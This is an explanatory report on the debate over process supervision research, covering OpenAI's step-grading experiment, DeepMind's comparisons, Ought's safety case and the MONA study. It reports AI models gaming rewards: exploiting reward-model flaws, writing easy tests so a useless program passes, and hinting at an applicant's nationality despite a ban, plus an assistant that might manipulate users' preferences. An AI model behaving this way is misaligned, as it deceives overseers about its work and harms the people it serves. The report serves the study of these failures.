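# The debate over whether publishing process supervision research advanced AI capabilities more than oversight

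## What step-level supervision is, and how safety research can speed up AI

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving feedback on each step of its written reasoning. Outcome supervision, the simpler alternative, gives feedback only on the final result. In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision worked better on hard mathematics problems, and argued that it was also safer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have disagreed about that result ever since. Some doubt that it was safety work at all, and some think such work should stay private. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. The debate then turned to how much step-level supervision had contributed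 to o1.

### Grading the answer, grading the steps

Language models do better on multi-stage problems when they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Researchers call that text the chain of thought. Suppose a model has to find the positive number x for which x² + 3 = 7, and writes this:

| Step | What the model writes | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract 3 from both sides, so x² = 4 | correct |
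| 2 | x² means 2 times x, so 2x = 4 | wrong |
| 3 | Divide both sides by 2, so x = 2 | none |

The answer is right, since 2² + 3 = 7, but the second step is wrong. Squaring and doubling give the same result when the number is 2, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer. If the 7 were 12, the same reasoning would give 4.5 instead of the correct answer, 3.

Under outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and marks the whole solution correct. Training on that label encourages every step, including the one that confuses squaring with doubling. Under process supervision, a person reads the solution line by line and marks step 2 as wrong. Step 3 has no label because Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first mistake. They did this partly to keep the comparison simple. For a wrong solution, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake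 somewhere, and step labels also show where the first one is. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage. They also noted that automatic grading misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as in the table.

Real models do this too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model on final answers alone. Their 2022 paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, includes the model's solution to a problem that asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered 12, but its working included the step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The team chose this example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

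It is impractical to pay people to grade every solution a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grades. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final results, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels. Lightman and colleagues built a PRM that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. In a made-up example, a PRM might give the three steps above 0.97, 0.04 and 0.5, for a score of about 0.02. A sound three-step solution at 0.95 per step would score about 0.86. Both solutions end in 2, so an ORM's training labels would not distinguish them.

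How developers use the scores matters a good deal for the later dispute. In best-of-N, they sample N solutions and keep the one that the reward model scores highest, which leaves the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores as rewards and train the model to produce solutions that earn higher ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, with rewards based on people's judgments of a model's outputs. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called end-to-end reinforcement learning, rewards only the final result of each attempt, not the individual steps. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only by best-of-N and called reinforcement learning a natural next step.

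*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a PRM can learn to exploit the PRM's systematic flaws, so that its scores rise while its reasoning does not improve. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this weakness to the PRM being a learned model, which is easier to game than a programmed check. Step labels are also harder to obtain than checks of final answers. In mathematics a program can check final answers, but the OpenAI team had to hire people to read steps. Later researchers have found ways to produce step labels automatically.

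### Why this looked like safety research

Safety researchers study the grading of steps as part of a larger problem called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines this as the ability to supervise models reliably even once they reach and pass roughly human-level performance, and credits the idea to a 2016 paper. In one of its examples, people with no medical training must get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has, but also much outdated and mistaken material, and the people supervising it cannot easily tell which they are getting.

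A list of steps might help someone who cannot verify a conclusion, because they may still be able to check each move that led to it. Lightman and colleagues expected that answers would often be hard to check outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues described a drawback of the method using the example of computer chip design. People can train a system to lay out chips by measuring the power use and area of the finished design, but they would need detailed expert knowledge of chip layout to grade the design process. Step-level supervision therefore helps most where people understand the work, while scalable oversight is about systems whose work people increasingly don't understand. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an overseer who sees such a system apparently misbehaving may not know how to respond.

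Uesato and colleagues cautioned that a model's written chain of thought need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's numerical activity. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how much someone can learn about what a model is really doing by reading its written reasoning.

A safety method imposes an "alignment tax" if it makes a model worse or more expensive. Companies are under pressure to release their most capable models, so they may skip a safety method that holds a model back. Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax: the method they considered safer also performed better. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain". The hope was that developers would adopt the method for its performance and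 get the safety benefits too.

### Capabilities externalities

A negative alignment tax can also be a reason for worry. If the safer method produces a stronger model, its developers have made AI stronger, whatever their intent. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) named this side effect in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and the debate has used their term since. They imagined a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher could build model B, which improves only that score, or model C, which also improves general capabilities. They called increases in general capabilities like model C's "*capabilities externalities*".

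Their definition of general capabilities included accuracy on typical tasks and "reasoning abilities on typical problems", so a method that improves mathematical reasoning would probably count as advancing capabilities. They thought a more intelligent system can avoid more failures but can also do more damage, so the net effect of capabilities on safety is unclear, and safety researchers should aim for work with a clearer safety benefit. One of their examples was training on people's preferences, as in RLHF. They argued that users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns what users prefer may simply become smarter.

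As a remedy, they proposed that researchers report how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capabilities, and try to increase the ratio of safety gains to capability gains. They illustrated this with image classifiers and anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection, so a higher anomaly detection score may reflect only a better classifier.

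That test is harder to apply to step-level supervision. In its experiment, OpenAI measured success by the share of mathematics problems for which the reward model picked a correct solution. Anyone who counts the result as safety progress has to cite something besides that number, such as reasoning that people can follow and have endorsed.

### How a safety result could speed up AI

A result like OpenAI's can speed up AI by two routes, which people in the debate do not always distinguish. The first is internal use, where the laboratory that makes a discovery builds it into its next model, whether or not anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI already had the step labels, the large language model GPT-4, and the reward models it had built from GPT-4. Internal use can also make a product reliable enough to sell. The essay *When is AI safety research harmful?* gives the example of a house-cleaning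 robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell such a robot at a profit, so research that removes the obvious failures makes a company more likely to deploy a very powerful system, which may still have subtler dangers.

The other route is publication, which lets competitors and academics use the result. Along with a description of the method, OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels, in the hope that "removing this significant barrier to entry will catalyze related research" on alignment. People with no interest in alignment can use the same labels. Even a competitor who ignored the data would learn from the paper that paying for step labels had worked at GPT-4's scale.

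Publication and internal use call for different precautions. Keeping a paper secret doesn't stop a laboratory from using the findings itself. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to either skip the research or keep its safety findings out of its own products, which would defeat much of their purpose. The evidence also differs, because outsiders can trace who used a public dataset but mostly have to guess what went into a company's unreleased training methods.

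Either effect should be measured against what would have happened anyway. The counterfactual speed-up from a piece of work is how much later a capability would have arrived without that work. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery four months later, the work sped up progress by roughly four months at most, unless the early result also attracted extra money or people.

Often the gain is smaller than that. A capability that needs several ingredients arrives only when the last one is ready. If good reward models are ready in March but there isn't enough computing power until September, having the reward models in January wouldn't bring the capability any sooner. If two methods can lead to the same capability, it arrives when the first of them succeeds. Step-level supervision had such an alternative in outcome-based reinforcement learning, so a reasoning model could in principle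 owe a lot to step labels or have turned out much the same without them.

People tend to forget that the same discount applies to the benefits. Defending a publication by saying that others would soon have found the result also reduces the credit due for finding it, unless the authors did something for safety that the others would have left out. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to leave capabilities to the rest of the field because so many people were already working on them. But if so many were, a little accidental help from safety researchers may not have changed much. The project proposal *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had thoroughly evaluated this tradeoff, and suggested that motivated reasoning was part of why researchers worried so little about it.

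### The dispute and the people in it

The disagreement over the 2023 paper is about whether making step-level supervision work and publishing it did more to help people oversee AI or more to make AI capable sooner. The paper itself first made the case for oversight. Its authors included Karl Cobbe, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI. Much of the rest of the argument was about related cases. In January 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing", speaking about AI in general (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that safety researchers could and should keep the two apart. Paul Christiano argued mainly about RLHF, which he had helped to develop, and considered it a mistake to avoid safety work merely because it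 also makes AI more useful. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team. *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked people who were deliberately advancing capabilities as an end in itself to stop until the field understood what it was doing. Soares made an exception for progress that comes as "a mournful negative externality to alignment research". Whether OpenAI's paper would qualify depends on whether it was alignment research, which the two sides disputed.

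## 2022: why safety researchers wanted to grade reasoning steps

Ought, an organization that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published a safety case for step-level supervision in April 2022, a year before OpenAI's result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* also promised that the approach would make AI more useful. It placed AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. At the other, developers train the whole system end to end for its final result, and the parts need not mean anything on their own.

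One of Ought's examples was an AI that advises a company on hiring and product launches. Its developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a supervisor who analyzed them with AI tools. Ought expected most real systems to mix the two. People already trust good process where they have no track record. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

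### Ought's argument

Ought's argument began with tasks whose outcomes can't be checked. Developers can easily find out whether a video kept someone watching or a short conversation changed someone's mind, so they can gather plenty of data and train AI to do these things very well. They can't gather thousands of results for thirty-year forecasts or AI policy. Ought therefore argued that if developers train only on outcomes, AI will get good at persuasion sooner than at long-range planning.

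Process supervision can avoid the need to wait for outcomes, provided that people can split a long task into short steps they can judge. For instance, an assistant asked whether iron supplements would help a particular person could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomized trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. People can demonstrate or grade each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help. Ought called this benefit better "differential capabilities", meaning that AI would improve more at tasks that help people handle AI well.

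Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, while Ought wanted to advance some capabilities ahead of others and thought the same work would make AI safer. Ought argued that these two goals converge in the long run, because people who can build only outcome-based systems will either be unable to use AI for most of what they care about or have very effective systems pursuing flawed objectives.

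The long-term case for grading steps was about flawed objectives. Developers cannot write down a goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward a measurable stand-in. A weak system can raise its score only by doing the task, but a much stronger one might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institution that does the scoring. Ought described process supervision as "safety by construction" because a system that isn't trained on outcome scores isn't rewarded for gaming them. The system can still learn to produce steps that merely look good to the graders, so the argument relies on people understanding the purpose of each step.

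Ought also thought that time was short. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had replaced structured systems with end-to-end training, which worked much better. Once developers have optimized a whole system for one number, its parts lose their separate meanings, and the change is hard to reverse. Ought therefore wanted good process-based methods to exist before early advanced systems ran into trouble, so that people could switch to them. It noted that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes, and hoped that "impressive results from process-based feedback" might change researchers' habits.

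A result can change habits across the field only if other people hear about it and the method performs well enough to impress them. By this reasoning, publishing a strong result on step-level supervision was a way to make AI safer, and the capability gain would help by persuading others to adopt the method.

In the comments, one reader doubted that process-based systems would stay process-based, because their operators would face strong pressure to optimize for the final metric. Another suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify outcomes more carefully. A third asked what Ought thought of the demand by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that people stop publishing capabilities research.

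### DeepMind's experiment

Ought gave most of the credit for its ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers, and tested it on 1,319 others.

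The simplest condition involved no training: the team showed the model five worked examples in its prompt. In another, the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written. The team counted this as process-based, because the model learns from every step. The other conditions used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many attempts and then trained on the best ones. What differed was how the team picked them:

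- Final-answer training kept solutions that reached the right answer.
- ORM training kept the whole solution that the outcome reward model scored highest.
- PRM training worked one step at a time. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, and the process reward model chose which one to continue from.

To build the PRM, the team paid people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. OpenAI's later PRM800K dataset had about 80 times as many.

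At test time the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The team measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems where the chosen answer was wrong. Reasoning error, which the paper calls trace error, is the share of *correctly answered* problems where people found at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
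|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| Prompt, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompt only | ORM | 27.8% | not measured |
| Prompt, then final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer training | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
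| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt, then ORM training | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM training | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM training | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The clearest comparison is between the model that learned only from final answers and the one that learned only from human solutions, both with majority voting. Out of 1,000 problems, the first would get about 765 right and the second about 777. But about 151 of the first model's correct answers would rest on faulty reasoning, compared with about 89 of the second's. Checking only final answers would miss this difference, because a right answer counts as a success however the model got there.

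The reasoning error figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. For the model trained on final answers, reasoning error was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%. The two ranges overlap a good deal, though the model trained on final answers also had the higher error when an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) chose the solutions.

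The experiment's accuracy results gave developers little reason to pay for step labels. Final-answer training produced similar results to imitation with one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. The best PRM-trained model did not beat the best ORM-trained one. All the models failed on 60% to 70% of pre-algebra problems from another dataset, whichever supervision they had received. In 2022, then, the evidence for process supervision was about the quality of the reasoning. OpenAI later claimed in its paper that process supervision also made models more accurate.

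The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its judgments of individual steps agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training against the ORM instead of the answer key cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. So in mathematics, developers could get much of the benefit of step labels without collecting any. The team warned that this might not hold in other fields, because in mathematics bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

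Better reasoning may also make a model's mistakes easier to catch. When the team let the system skip the 30% of problems where its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% in the best case) and about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues' main safety argument went beyond what they had measured. They imagined an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its developers train it for overall satisfaction, it may learn to nudge users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action separately, the assistant could still influence them, but training would not reward an action for making later praise easier to earn. Developers could also penalize manipulation, but only when they can detect it.

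GSM8K could not test this, because a model solving a word problem has no user to manipulate and a wrong step usually hurts its chances of getting the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expected a wider gap between process and outcome supervision in domains where bad behavior can earn good ratings. Math problems also have answer keys, and Ought thought process supervision was most needed for tasks without them.

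### Two meanings of process supervision

People have used "process supervision" to mean both restricting what an assistant's reward can include and checking its steps for mistakes. The argument about the assistant depends on the first meaning.

In the first sense, people or a reward model grade steps for correctness, as in the mathematics experiments. This definition does not specify how developers use the grades or whether they also reward the final result.

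Under the second meaning, "the reward for an action doesn't depend on the consequences of executing that action", as Christiano put it in a July 2023 comment on training language-model agents. The reward comes from an overseer's evaluation of the action, perhaps after reading a justification or a debate about it. The idea was already around in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* described "process-based" systems as ones that developers reward when people approve of their plans, and rarely or never for what the plans achieve.

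A system can satisfy Christiano's rule without showing its reasoning. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) concluded after an exchange with Karnofsky that an AI could brainstorm unobserved for five hours and still satisfy the rule, as long as it was cut off from the world during that time.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that shows the reverse case, where people grade every step and the scheme still breaks the rule. A language model had to solve programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests for the program, and a second model graded whether each test was valid and correct. Then it wrote the program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

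One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. Suppose the model writes ten correct tests, all describing isosceles triangles. The first step earns full marks because the grader checks only whether the tests are correct. A useless one-line program that always answers "True" would then pass all ten.

Whether the model learns this trick depends on which rewards count toward the first step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. In this experiment the grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so the total was roughly

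0.1 × (quality of the tests) + (share of tests passed).

If thorough tests lead to a program that passes 60% of them, writing those tests earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The easy tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so training favors them. Under Christiano's rule, the reward for writing tests can't include what happens afterward, so both sets earn 0.1 and the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

Farquhar and colleagues used identical grades to train one model with ordinary reinforcement learning and another on each step's own reward. The first model learned to write easy tests. It scored higher in training but did worse than the second on a separate set of good tests. The team had designed the task to make cheating easy to see and had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so the result shows that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how often it would. A co-author explained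 the distinction in a comment on a blog post about the work by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah: "You can have process-based feedback and still propagate rewards backwards in time."

Step grades can also depend on outcomes, because some automatic methods judge a step by how well things turn out when a model continues from it. In another of the team's tasks, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The team tried rewarding each summary based on the score of a frozen model's decision. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though it learned from one step at a time. To follow Christiano's rule, the overseer has to judge whether a step looks like a good idea without checking how it worked out.

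Under this rule, a model learns only from what an overseer approves of in advance, so it will miss strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend their method for the systems of the time. The method also does not prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as a program that lists the expected answer to each test. Christiano, too, thought there was a good chance that training under his rule would not be competitive.

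This makes it harder to claim both advantages of process supervision at once. The argument that it removes the incentive to tamper with outcome measures depends on Christiano's rule, which probably makes a system less capable. The negative alignment tax that OpenAI reported in 2023 came from grading steps for correctness. OpenAI used those grades only to choose among finished solutions, so its experiment did not test whether a model trained on them would learn to game the result.

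## May 2023: OpenAI's step-grading experiment and its claim of a negative alignment tax

DeepMind's 2022 experiment had found that process supervision improved a model's reasoning but not its accuracy. OpenAI tried again with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. This time the process reward model (PRM) picked out more correct answers than the outcome reward model (ORM). Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision was both safer and more effective. They had measured its effectiveness, but relied mostly on arguments from 2022 for the claim that it was safer.

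### Making and labeling the solutions

The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems that runs from pre-algebra to some calculus. Dan Hendrycks, who wanted safety researchers not to work on general capabilities, had led the team that built MATH. Lightman and colleagues thanked Hendrycks for feedback on their paper.

MATH normally has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, OpenAI had to collect labels on many solutions to the same training problems, and it worried that a model would overfit, learning the quirks of those problems instead of a general skill. So it moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500, chosen at random.

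The generator, a single model, wrote all the solutions for the main experiment. OpenAI started with GPT-4 before any RLHF and trained it further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. The team then had the model write solutions to training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them for one pass so that it would put each step on its own line. They intended this last stage to teach the format but no new skills.

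People then read the solutions and gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct and reasonable, and it makes progress toward the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step is acceptable but makes no progress. Labelers could also use this label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.
- **Negative:** the step is wrong or unreasonable.

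One problem in PRM800K, the dataset of these labels, is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). GPT-4 began by restating the question and proposing to factor both numbers, and the labeler marked both steps neutral. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeler marked that step negative and didn't have to grade the thirteen steps that followed, which led to an answer of 320,000 instead of the correct 40,000.

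People who could grade the steps were hard to find. In a July 2023 talk that OpenAI posted, Hunter Lightman said the team recruited mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job for slightly more money. Before the main phase, each labeler had to grade 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI continued to include check questions after the screening and removed labelers whose work became too sloppy.

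For about the first 5% of the data, labelers graded several alternative versions of each step, and could write their own if all of them were bad. They spent a lot of time on long, repetitive solutions that went nowhere. OpenAI then switched to generating whole solutions in advance and ending the task at the first step labeled negative. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that, in fields without an answer key, step labels then take about as much work as outcome labels, because someone judging the outcome must look for a mistake anyway and can stop after finding one.

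When choosing which solutions to pay people to label, OpenAI also looked for ones that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labeling an obviously bad solution would do little to improve the reward model. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. Choosing training examples for how much a model can learn from them is called active learning. OpenAI repeated the process for ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. As a result, only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73% of the individual steps were correct.

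OpenAI used the answer key to find solutions with wrong answers. The labelers could also see the correct final answer (though not a worked solution), which sometimes helped them correct their own misunderstandings. Ought had recommended process supervision mainly for tasks whose outcomes nobody can check. The OpenAI experiment can't show how well people would label steps on such tasks, or how efficiently a developer could choose what to label.

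### Scoring a solution

Because the PRM's training labels stop at the first mistake, its estimate for each step is in effect the chance that the step is right *given* that the earlier steps are. That is why multiplying the estimates gives the probability that the whole solution is right:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the generator writes two solutions to the same problem, each with three steps.

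| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Best-of-N selection would choose B. A's first two steps look better than any step in B, but a single doubtful step is enough to rule out a solution.

Multiplying the step scores also slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 give 0.61, even though each step in the longer solution scores higher. Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step would avoid this. Lightman and colleagues tried that, and also tried counting neutral steps as wrong instead of right, but the four combinations performed similarly, solving between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems. The team used the best one, which multiplies the step scores and counts neutral steps as right.

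The ORM, which is simpler, reads the whole solution and then gives one estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

### What the reward models achieved

For each of the 500 test problems, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions. A majority vote, the ORM or the PRM then settled on one answer, and a program compared it with the answer key. The conference version of the paper by Lightman and colleagues gives these results:

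| Method | Problems solved | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 348 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |

The PRM did better than both alternatives for every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. In the July talk, Lightman illustrated why with a hard trigonometry problem on which the generator may make an algebra error in 99 solutions and get one right. A vote will miss the correct solution, but a reward model that can spot the errors will find it. In an example the team admitted to cherry-picking, the generator solved a problem only 0.1% of the time, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first.

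Most of the improvement over the earlier record on MATH came from a stronger base model, more mathematical text and a lot of sampling. The previous best result that Lightman cited in OpenAI's talk was 50.3%, by Google's Minerva model. GPT-4 with the extra mathematical training and a majority vote reached 69.6%, about 19 percentage points higher, without a reward model. This comparison is rough because OpenAI used only a tenth of the test problems. The ORM added 2.8 points, and replacing it with the PRM added another 5.8. A critic could blame only those 5.8 points on process supervision in this experiment, and a developer would have to generate 1,860 solutions per question to get them. A bigger effect would have to come from other uses of the reward model, such as training the generator.

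GPT-4's training data probably included some MATH problems, since people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues saw no clear signs that the model had memorized any, and expected contamination to help all three methods about equally. They also tested the reward models, this time with 100 solutions per question, on exams released after GPT-4's training data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12, two mathematics competitions.

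| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM came first on every exam, and its overall lead over the ORM was larger than on MATH. The ORM did worse than majority voting in all three AP subjects. The samples are small (the calculus gap is eight questions), but the results make it unlikely that the main finding depended on leaked test problems. They also show that a reward model trained on mathematics could help with chemistry and physics questions, though these subjects are fairly close to mathematics.

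### Separating the labels from the data

The main comparison doesn't fairly test step labels against outcome labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. OpenAI trained the PRM on PRM800K, which active learning had filled with convincing mistakes. It trained the ORM on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a dataset more than ten times as large that shared no solutions with the PRM's. The PRM had better-chosen data but the ORM had more, and it's hard to know which advantage was bigger. OpenAI couldn't simply train the ORM on PRM800K, because nearly all of those solutions were wrong. It tried adding random solutions to balance right and wrong answers, but this didn't improve the ORM.

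Another problem was that an answer key marks some badly reasoned solutions as correct. These false positives made some of the ORM's training labels misleading. Whether outcome supervision is to blame is partly a matter of definition.

Paying people to label enough new data to settle these questions would have cost too much. Instead, the team treated the large PRM as a substitute for human labelers. They had a much smaller model, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4, write between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. They then trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. The solution from the start of this report that confuses squaring with doubling (and still gets x = 2) would receive these labels, assuming that the large PRM notices the mistake:

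| Source of the labels | Label |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Whole solution correct |
| Large PRM, used for outcome supervision | Whole solution wrong |
| Large PRM, used for process supervision | Step 1 correct, step 2 wrong |

The large PRM counted a step as wrong if it put the chance of a negative label above 20%. For outcome supervision, it marked a solution correct only if every step passed.

Step labels produced the best small reward models at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then labels from the answer key. The gap between the last two shows the damage from false positives. The gap between step labels and whole-solution labels from the same labeler shows the value of knowing where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues thought this second gap was more relevant, because MATH probably exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they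 encouraged readers to make up their own minds.

This is much better evidence than the headline figures that step labels help. One limitation is that the labeler was itself a model trained on human step labels. Its mistakes may be more regular than those of human graders, and easier for another model to compensate for.

It also helps explain why DeepMind had found no difference in accuracy. In the small-scale results, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of labeled solutions grew. DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In the July talk, Lightman suggested that the advantage might shrink again with far more data, because an ORM could perhaps learn where solutions go wrong without step labels. If so, step labels are a way to learn the same thing from less data, and a developer with plenty of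 automatically graded problems might not need them. That affects how much step-level supervision could have sped up AI.

The team used the same setup to measure the benefit of active learning. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, used it to score 1,000 more per problem, and selected the most convincing, four-fifths of which had wrong answers. Judging by the slopes of the fitted trend lines, labeling these solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. The estimate is for a single round of selection with small models. When the team retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had for PRM800K, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the results were no better.

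### The claim of a negative alignment tax

In its announcement, OpenAI claimed that process supervision has an important alignment benefit because it "directly trains the model" to reason in ways that people endorse. In the paper, Lightman and colleagues called the method "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using outcomes as a stand-in for good behavior. They wrote that their results "show that process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", and added that nobody knew how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

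But OpenAI did not use process supervision to train the generator in this experiment; it used the step labels only to train the PRM. When it trained the generator on its own solutions to teach it the line-by-line format, it kept only those with correct final answers, which is a form of outcome supervision. The sentence in the announcement is about what process supervision would do if used to train the generator. Lightman and colleagues said clearly in the paper that they were leaving this out, and in July Lightman still described it as an open question how to use the labels to train models that write better solutions.

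The team also didn't check whether the chosen solutions were well reasoned. They counted a problem as solved if the final answer was right. DeepMind had paid people to look for faulty steps behind correct answers, and found that the type of supervision affected how often these occurred. OpenAI didn't report how often they occurred in its 391 solved problems. Solutions chosen by the PRM probably contained fewer hidden mistakes than those chosen by the ORM, because the PRM was trained to detect such mistakes.

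In the talk that OpenAI posted, Lightman was more cautious, saying that process supervision was *possibly* an example of a negative alignment tax, and contrasted it with "end-to-end optimization", which often leads to reasoning that people can't interpret. The experiment can't support that contrast either. Both reward models chose from the same pool of solutions by the same generator, so an ORM could not have made the reasoning any less readable. To test the claim, OpenAI would have had to train one generator against each reward model, then compare their accuracy and reasoning. It would also have needed a task where a model can score well by behaving badly, which is hard to arrange when the task is to solve an equation.

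One result does have some bearing on safety. Choosing the best of many samples tests a reward model, because more samples make it more likely that one is wrong in a way the model fails to detect. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number of samples rose, so the extra samples included wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM's results held steady on the same samples, which is at least weak evidence that a PRM is harder to exploit. Reinforcement learning would be a much tougher test, since it can push the generator toward faulty solutions that it would almost never have written by chance.

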